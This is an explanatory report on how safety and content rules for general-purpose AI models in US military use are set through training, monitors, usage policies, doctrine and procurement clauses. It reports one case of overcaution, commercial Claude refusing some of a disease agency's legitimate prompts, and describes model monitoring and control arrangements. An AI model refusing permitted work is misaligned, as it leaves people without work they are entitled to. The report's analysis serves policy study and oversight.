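# Safety and content standards for military AI, and whether procurement rules can set them

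## General-purpose models in military use and what governs their behaviour

Safety and content standards for military AI are rules about what armed forces may do with AI models and how the models must behave when soldiers, analysts and officials use them. A government can set these rules in statute, in military policy or in the terms on which it buys AI. A procurement rule is a binding general instruction on what government contracts must contain. Contracts matter because armed forces now get much of their AI from companies that built it for civilian customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

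These companies sell general-purpose models, which are AI models, usually large language models, that developers train without a single task in mind and customers use for many. Developers train a model by running it over enormous quantities of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output follows the patterns in the text. The trained model can write memos, summarise reports and produce code. When connected to other software, it can also carry out a chain of steps with little supervision.

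The buyer of a proximity fuze, which sets off a shell at a certain distance from its target, can specify that distance, the temperatures the fuze must survive and the acceptable share of duds, then fire a sample from each batch to check that it meets these requirements. No comparable list exists for a language model, because nobody knows in advance everything its users will type. The developer also made most of the choices about the model's behaviour with other customers in mind.

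Those choices can suit a government user poorly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Presumably a question about a pathogen that looks alarming from a member of the public is routine at a disease agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness.

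### Three current uses

The most widespread military use of general-purpose models is office work. In December 2025 the Defense Department announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The ChatGPT version supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. In June, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number of GenAI.mil users at 1.5 million. By September more than 2 million people were using it in a single week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*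 (Graham, 2026).

All three models on the portal have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers the security of the hosting, not what a model will answer or how well.

Anthropic says US national security agencies have used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Much of this work happens on classified networks, where the suppliers and the method of deployment differ from those on GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The eight include model developers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, whose role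 is at least partly to host models.

Analysts used Claude in several places, including the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform supplied by the software company Palantir. The department used Claude there to analyse intelligence data and has since had to move to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries BBC reporting. Maven combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to officials cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the platform was opened to every Marine Corps command in October.

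The most consequential use, proposing targets, also takes place in Maven. The software assembles intelligence into a recommendation, which military staff review before a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran that began in February 2026. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have very little time to check that a proposed target is legitimate, and that a design flaw in the software can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work.

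On the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press accounts have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. It is unclear whether, or how much, a language model contributed, because Maven uses more than one kind of algorithm and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry's findings. The military did use language models in the campaign. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement that the military used Grok in the strikes on Iran.

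Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so they don't get them.

### The three layers of control

The most useful public account of what governs such a model's behaviour is in a California district court's order of 27 August 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop two contractual prohibitions on the military use of Claude, the department excluded it as a supplier, and the company sued. The court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and how they carry over to Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic developed from government feedback for national security customers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The description relies heavily on Anthropic's declarations, but the court treated these facts as undisputed.

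Training is the deepest layer. Anthropic uses various techniques, known as alignment, to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Whatever disposition this produces is in the weights, so it stays with the model on any network and applies to every prompt, whether or not a contract mentions the subject. Claude Gov has its own version of this training. The court attributed the refusals the disease agency encountered to its use of the commercial model rather than a tailored one, which gives some idea of the difference.

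Real-time safeguards in commercial Claude can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced form of these safeguards, a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

The word "safeguards" usually means technical measures that shape or block a model's outputs, including both training and separate filters of this sort. A usage policy, by contrast, is the developer's contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Defense Department work was shorter than its commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.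 The court called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department uses the model.

The two prohibitions at the centre of the dispute therefore rested on a promise. Training the model to refuse can probably back them up in crude cases, such as when a user announces an unlawful purpose. But the model can respond only to the information it has, and a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether it is part of a properly authorised investigation or a programme for watching the whole population. Telling them apart requires facts from inside the user's organisation, which a monitor that only scores prompts would also lack.

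### From developer to military user

Other firms stand between the company that makes a model and the military that uses it, and these parties differ considerably in what they can see or change. Claude is the best-documented case.

The developer trains the model and hands it over to the department or a prime contractor. According to the evidence before the California court, Anthropic cannot then view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the deployed model. The department had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but it later retreated from the claim that the company had a back door. A deployed model also does not change on its own, and nobody patches it like ordinary software. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely.

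The cloud provider hosts the model and, with the department, runs security tests and independent evaluations on each new version before it is approved for operational use. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

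An integrator is a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it supplies to the military, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven. The integrator decides how its product calls on the model and what data the model receives, and it can replace the model with another. By September 2026 the Maven work had moved off Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better, and had found Grok faster than either. The integrator also matters legally, because the companies running the platforms were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A developer's terms may therefore reach soldiers only through another company's contract.

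Military users see the prompts and the answers, and the department decides which version of the model to approve and when to replace it. Users cannot retrain the model, but they choose what to ask and what to do with the reply. For most purposes, only they can know whether a use falls within the agreed limits.

A developer may learn about operations by word of mouth. One of the department's grievances was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put on the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no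 objection to the use.

The developer still has influence over the model. A federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a related designation in September 2026, accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch" but thought this beside the point. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", in the words quoted in Bot Mutiny. The two courts were considering different moments. The developer has no control over the model between versions but a great deal at each replacement, where the check on it is the testing before approval. A buyer that wants the best available model will replace it often.

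Google, OpenAI and xAI are not necessarily in the same position as Anthropic, because their models run on different networks under different arrangements. A company that hosts its own model could have more access to it than one that delivers it to someone else's servers. Vincent reported that a Senate bill from October 2026 would require the largest AI contractors to tell the department who has access to their weights and training. The bill suggests that the department does not routinely get this information.

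### Users, products and outputs

Demands that sound alike can restrict different things. For example, a buyer and a supplier who want no machine to decide alone to kill someone could limit the user, by agreeing that the department will not use the model to select and attack targets without human approval. They could instead set a requirement for the product, so that the targeting software cannot pass on a recommendation until a named officer has confirmed it. Or they could set a requirement for the model's outputs, so that it must refuse to issue an order to fire, or must state its doubts about the intelligence with every target it proposes.

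Whether a rule limits the user, the product or its outputs determines who can break it and who would notice. A usage policy limits the user, so only the military can breach it, and the supplier will seldom find out. An engineer can inspect a product requirement, such as a confirmation step, before delivery, but the step does not show whether an officer read the file. A demand that a model be truthful or politically neutral is a requirement on outputs, or content rule. Whether the model meets it depends mostly on the developer's training, and testers can check only by sampling, because the same model may answer a reworded prompt differently.

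The distinction also clarifies the main US dispute of 2026. The department wanted contracts that permit "any lawful use", a term that removes the developer's limits on the user but does not by itself change the model's trained refusals. A department that also wants fewer refusals has to ask for a different model, as the disease agency in effect did.

How much of this can a government settle through its purchasing terms, and how much is left to legislators, military commanders or the developer? Officials must first decide what to require, then find a legal instrument that can impose it. They have to draft the term on permitted uses and any rule about content, and the developer then has to make the model behave accordingly. The department has to test the model and monitor it in service, and both sides need a way to enforce the terms when they disagree. The United States offers the most evidence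 on each step, because its Defense Department, the department's suppliers, two courts and Congress spent much of 2026 fighting over these terms. Older procurement rules and other governments' choices provide comparisons.

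## Deciding what to require: law, ethics, safety and content

Suppose the Defense Department wants to buy a system in which a general-purpose model reads intelligence reports and proposes targets, and an officer approves or rejects each proposal before a strike. Maven already works roughly this way. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that puts more weight on speed. A version of the department's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

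People drafting requirements for military AI can borrow from the law of war, military policy on autonomous weapons, lists of ethical principles and safety engineering. Most of that material is about people and weapons, and very little concerns the text a model produces.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, regardless of what software helped plan it. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution obliges planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these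 rules most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

A model can help with distinction by gathering evidence about what a building is used for, and it might estimate how many people are inside. Whether that number is excessive depends on how much the strike matters to the operation, which is for the commander to judge.

These duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks. CNN reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where militaries may use AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the norms "contested and incomplete". Outsiders can rarely check compliance, because whether a strike was lawful depends on what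 the commander knew at the time, which is usually secret.

A clause requiring the model to "comply with the law of armed conflict" would therefore sound strict but give very little guidance, because a tester who saw only a proposed target could not tell whether it was lawful.

Legal review of new weapons is the part of this law closest to procurement. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. A review happens before the weapon enters service and produces a written result, so a contract can require the supplier to provide the test data the lawyers need. But software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon. If it does, someone has to decide whether each new version of the model is a modification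 that needs another review.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the planners of a strike on a building may have days. That is a decent reason for loose wording in a policy that covers both. Human Rights Watch (2023) nonetheless criticised the department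 for keeping the 2012 phrase without clarifying it, and a contract that copies the phrase sets no measurable requirement.

The directive binds only the department, which can also change it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the one to work from for now.

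It is unclear whether that text covers the target-proposal system. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a platform that shows an officer recommendations looks more like an intelligence tool than a weapon. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators, as long as an operator decides which to engage. Just Security found it unclear how the directive would classify AI that advises commanders on courses of action.

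The directive's toughest safeguard requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and the target-proposal system would not need this approval whether or not it counts as one. The classification matters more for the directive's other requirements, such as realistic testing and a legal review, which do apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

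The exemption assumes that the officer, not the model, selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is arguably what the model does when it puts a building on the list. If an officer has only moments to review each proposal, approval may add little to the model's choice. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

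Outsiders have little evidence of how the department applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The department still said little about specific weapons in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has since legislated on notification when the department waives the directive's requirements, in a provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

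The directive's less famous paragraphs are more useful to a drafter. A weapon's interface must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An engineer can check all of these requirements on a delivered product. The directive has no rule on what a model may output, but it calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

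A Senate committee has tried to specify what "human judgment" requires in the same way. Its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of "target selection data and logic", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

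### The US and NATO principles

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and documentation. "Reliable" means that the AI has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within them throughout its life. "Governable" means that the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch it off when it behaves in ways they did not intend.

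NATO's principles of responsible use are largely similar: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO adopted them in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. They are commitments by allied governments, so a supplier has no duty under them unless a contract creates one.

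Both lists describe good practice but don't define what counts as meeting it. The directive instructs two senior officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the US principles, which suggests that the US list lacks them. That work needs staff, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its responsible AI implementation plan unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

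The five principles remain in the 2023 directive, but the policy around them has changed. The department redefined responsible AI in January 2026, and *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, describes this as a departure from the earlier emphasis on assurance throughout a system's life. In June, NSPM-11 replaced the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI. Agencies must now ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

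The new definitions are tidier than the old principles but, as written, no easier to test. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a contract still has to specify the requirement and the conditions. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, relates more closely to a model's outputs. The memorandum also forbids embedding ideological bias, and the government has separate neutrality rules on that subject.

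One advantage of the 2020 version of the reliability principle for drafters is that it ties testing to well-defined uses. A contract that allows any lawful use defines hardly any specific uses, but the department can reconcile the two by applying the principle to each application, such as the target-proposal system, instead of to the underlying model.

### System safety

Defence engineers have a more exact tradition, called system safety, for finding the ways a product could hurt people and reducing the danger to a level that a responsible official accepts. The US standard is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 change as the current edition. The directive requires weapon designers to follow the standard. Its management, analysis, evaluation and verification tasks are numbered, so a contracting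 officer can require them by number in a contract.

Engineers list the hazards, then rate how severe an accident each could cause and how likely that accident is. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk. The worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
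|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A proximity fuze can set off its shell too close to the gun and kill the crew. Engineers can trace the faults that would cause this, fire samples and estimate how often it would happen. If they rate the probability as "occasional", the risk is high, and they must either improve the design or find a senior official willing to accept the risk.

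Software is harder to assess because it does not wear out at a measurable rate. A bug produces the same error whenever the same conditions recur. The standard, as quoted in a tutorial from NDIA, a defence industry association, states that software assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has. NDIA's briefing on the method, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), traces it to a handbook published in 2010.

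The standard has five software control categories, ranging from autonomous software, which can cause an accident without anyone having a chance to intervene, to software with no effect on safety. Developers must do more work when the software has more control or could cause a worse accident. The work ranges from safety tests alone to a full analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code.

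The worst accident the target-proposal system could cause is catastrophic. How much control the system has depends on how officers use it. If they examine the evidence, the software only informs their decision and belongs in one of the lower categories. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, it comes close to controlling the strike. The same software could therefore deserve different ratings in two headquarters.

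A deeper problem is that much of this analysis depends on reading the software. An analyst can follow the lines of code that decide when a fuze arms, but nobody can read a language model's billions of weights to find when it will mistake a school for a barracks. Testing is still possible, but the results hold only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy may try deceptions the testers did not think of. The model's errors can also cluster, since one outdated map may produce wrong proposals across a whole city.

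The method is still worth using on the finished product. The standard covers hazards from autonomy and AI, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. A general-purpose model has no finite list of hazards, but an integrator can name a specific hazard, such as the system proposing a protected site as a target, and design against it. For example, separate software could compare every proposal with the no-strike list, the military's record of sites it must not attack.

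### Four requirements for one system

The clauses below apply these sources to the target-proposal system. Their numbers are only illustrations. The easiest to specify and check is a process requirement:

> For every proposal, the system shall keep for ten years the model version, the data given to the model, the full text of the proposal, the reviewing officer's name, and the times the officer opened and decided it.

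An engineer can test this before delivery by submitting sample proposals and retrieving the records. The clause borrows from the Senate draft but leaves out the "logic" of the selection, because a language model's explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The records would show how long officers spent on each proposal, but a supplier's contract cannot give them more time. That depends on commanders and on military procedure, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff already have detailed standards, including a 230-page manual on developing and approving targets described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016). US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take about 170 hours a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent on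 proposals they rejected. That seems manageable for a large command, although qualified reviewers may be scarce, so rushed review is probably in large part a choice about tempo and staffing.

A reliability requirement needs more preparation:

> On a test set that the supplier has not seen, no more than 1 in 1,000 proposals shall name a protected site, and the system shall find at least 90% of the military objectives. Each new version of the model shall meet both figures before it enters service.

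The second figure is needed because a system that proposed nothing would pass the first. Both are precise enough for a contract if the parties agree on the test set and how to mark it. If testers see no errors in a run of independent proposals, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the number of proposals. They would therefore need about 3,000 error-free proposals to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a limit of 1 in a million.

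Engineers can measure a system's error rate, but officials have to decide what rate to accept. Over 13,000 proposed targets, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would put 13 protected sites on the target list, any of which could be a school. A system that passes the test can still make mistakes in real use if the intelligence it relies on is older than the intelligence used in the test.

It would be tempting to write the content requirement as a duty to be truthful about uncertainty, but a tester could not mark that. A narrower version is better:

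> Each proposal shall state the date of the newest intelligence on the site and report any signs of civilian use in the data given to the model. In acceptance tests, the system shall report at least 95% of such signs that testers place in the files.

Ordinary software can stamp the date. To check the rest, testers can add a playground to an image description or a school to a list of addresses, then count how often it appears in the model's output. The threshold matters because a language model will eventually miss a sign, and a clause that demanded every one would put the supplier in breach from the start. This is the only one of the four requirements that directly governs the content of the output the officer receives, and the drafter has to invent most of it because the older sources contain nothing like it.

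The use requirement is the shortest:

> The department shall not strike a target that the system has proposed unless an officer with authority over the strike has approved that individual target.

The word "individual" closes a gap in the directive, which lets an operator select a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the directive then allows the swarm to hunt for the separate tanks. This clause would require an approval for each tank, and a commander might reasonably reject it for that reason.

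The wording is precise enough for a contract, but like any limit on the user, it is hard for the supplier to police. The department holds the approval records that would reveal a breach.

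## Choosing the legal instrument

The requirement that the target-proposal system report signs of civilian use could go in an act of Congress, a regulation, an internal memorandum or a single contract. Even if the wording is identical, the choice of instrument determines who has to obey the requirement, whether outsiders can comment on it and how easily a later official can drop it.

Most US contract terms come from two rulebooks. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) covers government contracts in general, and its defence supplement (DFARS) adds rules for the Defense Department. Both contain standard clauses and prescriptions, which tell contracting officers when to use the clauses. A class deviation is an agency's authorised departure from these rules for a whole class of contracts. An other transaction agreement (OT) is one the department makes outside the FAR, often for a prototype.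 Flow-down is a contractor's duty to pass a term on to its subcontractors and suppliers.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Public consultation | Whom it binds | Speed of change | Reach to subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Hearings and votes, but no duty to take comments | Whomever it names | Months to years; repeal takes another statute | If the text covers them |
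| FAR or DFARS clause | FAR Council, or the Defense Department for the DFARS | Normally yes | Contracting officers, and contractors who sign it | Often years | If the clause requires flow-down |
| Class deviation | An agency, for its own contracts | Usually none | The same people as a clause | Days or weeks | If its clauses require flow-down |
| Department memorandum | The secretary or a senior official | None | The department's staff | Immediate | Only through later contracts |
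| Solicitation template | The contracting policy office | None | Nobody, until an officer uses it | Days | If the officer adds flow-down |
| Negotiated contract | A contracting officer and a supplier | None | The two parties | Weeks to months | If it requires flow-down |
| OT | An agreements officer and a supplier | None | The two parties | Days to months | If the parties negotiate it |

### Speed and durability

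Congress could write a standard into law fairly quickly, because it passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the department could not withdraw that standard. But Congress often leaves the detail to a later regulation. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a security framework for the department's AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The department must then amend the DFARS to apply the framework to companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. According to *CMMC for AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Congress set no deadline for either step and asked only for a status update by June 2026.

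The regulations that implement a statute can come years after it. In May 2026 the Department of Defense proposed a rule on foreign ownership of contractors to carry out parts of the defence acts for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 (*Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (DFARS), 2026). An official told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) that most of the DFARS comes from statutes and that the department still had a backlog of them to implement.

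A class deviation can take effect the day an official signs it. In July 2026 the Department of Defense reissued its deviation on supply chain security, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), with immediate effect. The department was replacing a version only weeks old, and it told contracting officers to remove or revise terms on CMMC, a cybersecurity certification for contractors that had taken years to finalise.

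Memorandums are quick to issue but bind only the department's staff. In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave staff 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, as Jessica Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Suppliers had no duty under the memo until they signed a contract containing the language.

A template leaves more to the individual officer. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the department issued guidance on the White House's requirements for truthful and politically neutral models. One template helps the office that needs the model choose what the supplier must disclose. Others contain wording for the contract and for the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Compliance with the requirements is mandatory, but the services and agencies can tailor the wording,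 so two of them could buy the same model on different terms.

### The missing DFARS clause

As of December 2026, there appears to be no DFARS clause, in force or publicly proposed, on how an AI model must behave or what the Department of Defense may use it for. The obvious place for one is part 239, which covers information technology and also national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, command of forces, weapons and similar functions, which are often exempt from civilian rules. The version that took effect on 1 February 2026, in the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, prescribes clauses on telecommunications and cloud computing but none on AI. Section 1513 should eventually produce a clause on AI security, but not one on a model's behaviour or use.

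Civilian purchasing has moved faster. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a clause that *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) calls the first acquisition regulation clause specifically about AI systems. But the FAR still has gaps too. In October it had no rule on agencies' use of AI to judge bids, and industry and legal experts were urging the FAR Council to set standards, according to *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026).

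### When a supplier may restrict use

The DFARS steers contracting officers towards products that companies already sell commercially. For larger information technology purchases, an officer can buy something else only if the head of the contracting activity determines in writing that no commercial item is suitable.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that commercial products come with the seller's terms. FAR part 12, the usual route for buying AI, limits the government's power to impose requirements that are not customary in the market, and sellers need not grant the government broader rights than other customers get. The government can ask for more, but the seller has to agree and will often want something in return. A developer's usage policy is therefore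 the normal starting point for a commercial purchase.

For cloud services, part 239 requires the contracting officer to attach the provider's applicable terms to the contract, after checking with counsel that they are consistent with federal law and the agency's needs. The officer can cite those needs to object to a usage policy that would block the planned work. But the provider does not have to change its policy, so the officer may have to negotiate or find another supplier.

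Other routes differ in how much the parties can negotiate. An agency that adds an AI feature to its existing office software gets the terms of the existing licence, and would have to reopen the whole deal to change them. An agency that orders from GSA's schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated agreements, gets the terms GSA accepted. Within the FAR, part 15 gives agencies the most freedom to negotiate tailored terms, but they often avoid it because it is slow. Under an OT, a supplier can restrict use to the extent that the department agrees.

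Suppliers can sometimes restrict military use, depending on the procurement route and the terms they negotiate. Tillipman makes the less familiar point that default commercial terms also constrain the government, which struggles to obtain audit rights, transparency and data protection from sellers that don't offer them to other customers. The government would have the same difficulty imposing a safety requirement.

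### One requirement by three routes

Suppose the department wants the target-proposal system to report at least 95% of the signs of civilian use that testers place in the files, and wants each new version of the model to pass the same test.

Under a FAR contract directly with the developer, the office that needs the system writes the safety and content requirements into the statement of work. If that office left them out, no standard clause would supply them. The contracting officer may also find that no commercial customer gets a guarantee that the system meets such requirements, in which case the developer can refuse to give one or ask for more money. The attached licence might disclaim any promise about accuracy, as software licences commonly do, so the contract has to specify which document prevails.

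A DFARS clause would help when a contracting office forgets to include the standards, but it could fail to cover commercial products. Under the overhauled DFARS, a clause does not apply to commercial products and services if its prescription does not mention them, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Since companies sell most general-purpose models commercially, leaving out that one sentence could exempt nearly the whole market.

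An other transaction (OT) agreement has neither the standard clauses nor the limits of part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The department can ask for 95% even if no other customer gets it, but the agreement will include this requirement only if the negotiators remember to ask for it and the developer accepts it. That is less likely when the negotiators are in a hurry. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated an agreement in a few days in February 2026, though OpenAI has not identified its legal form. The requirement could also be lost later if the prototype succeeds and the parties write a new agreement for production. The agreement will have a procedure for settling disputes over the test only if the parties include one.

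When the department buys the system from an integrator such as Palantir, its contract obliges the integrator to deliver a system that passes the test. The integrator gets the model from the developer under a separate commercial licence, to which the department is not a party. The developer has no duty to meet the 95% figure unless the department's contract requires the integrator to pass the requirement on to the developer (flow-down) and the developer accepts the term. Without that duty, if the developer released a new version that caught only 80% of the signs, only the integrator would be in breach.

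The integrator might still meet the requirement by adding its own software to search the files for schools and playgrounds, and could then pass the test even with a worse model. But it could not make up for missing information about how the model was trained, which only the developer has. Harper reports that the Pentagon recognises in its October guidance that the information a contractor can supply will vary with its relationship to the developer.

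The department can also buy the same model by two routes at once. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year other transaction (OT) agreement for prototypes, while Claude also reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven. A safety requirement in the OT would not by itself have protected people affected by Maven's use of Claude.

The department could close this gap with a rule modelled on its cloud rules. Officers can generally buy cloud services only from a provider with a security authorisation, whether it is a "contractor or subcontractor, regardless of tier". The officer checks the provider's authorisation, so the rule does not depend on each company passing a contract term to the next. A similar AI rule could require every model version in a delivered system, whoever made it, to be on a list of versions that had passed the department's tests. The developer would not have to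 promise anything, but it would lose sales if its model failed the tests.

### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman argues that the United States increasingly governs military AI through deals with individual suppliers, an approach she calls "regulation by contract". The parties negotiate in private, their agreement binds nobody else, and they can amend it whenever both agree. The rules for surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight therefore lack the public deliberation and durability of legislation. In practice, enforcement depends on the technical controls the supplier keeps after delivery, which vary with how the model reaches its users.

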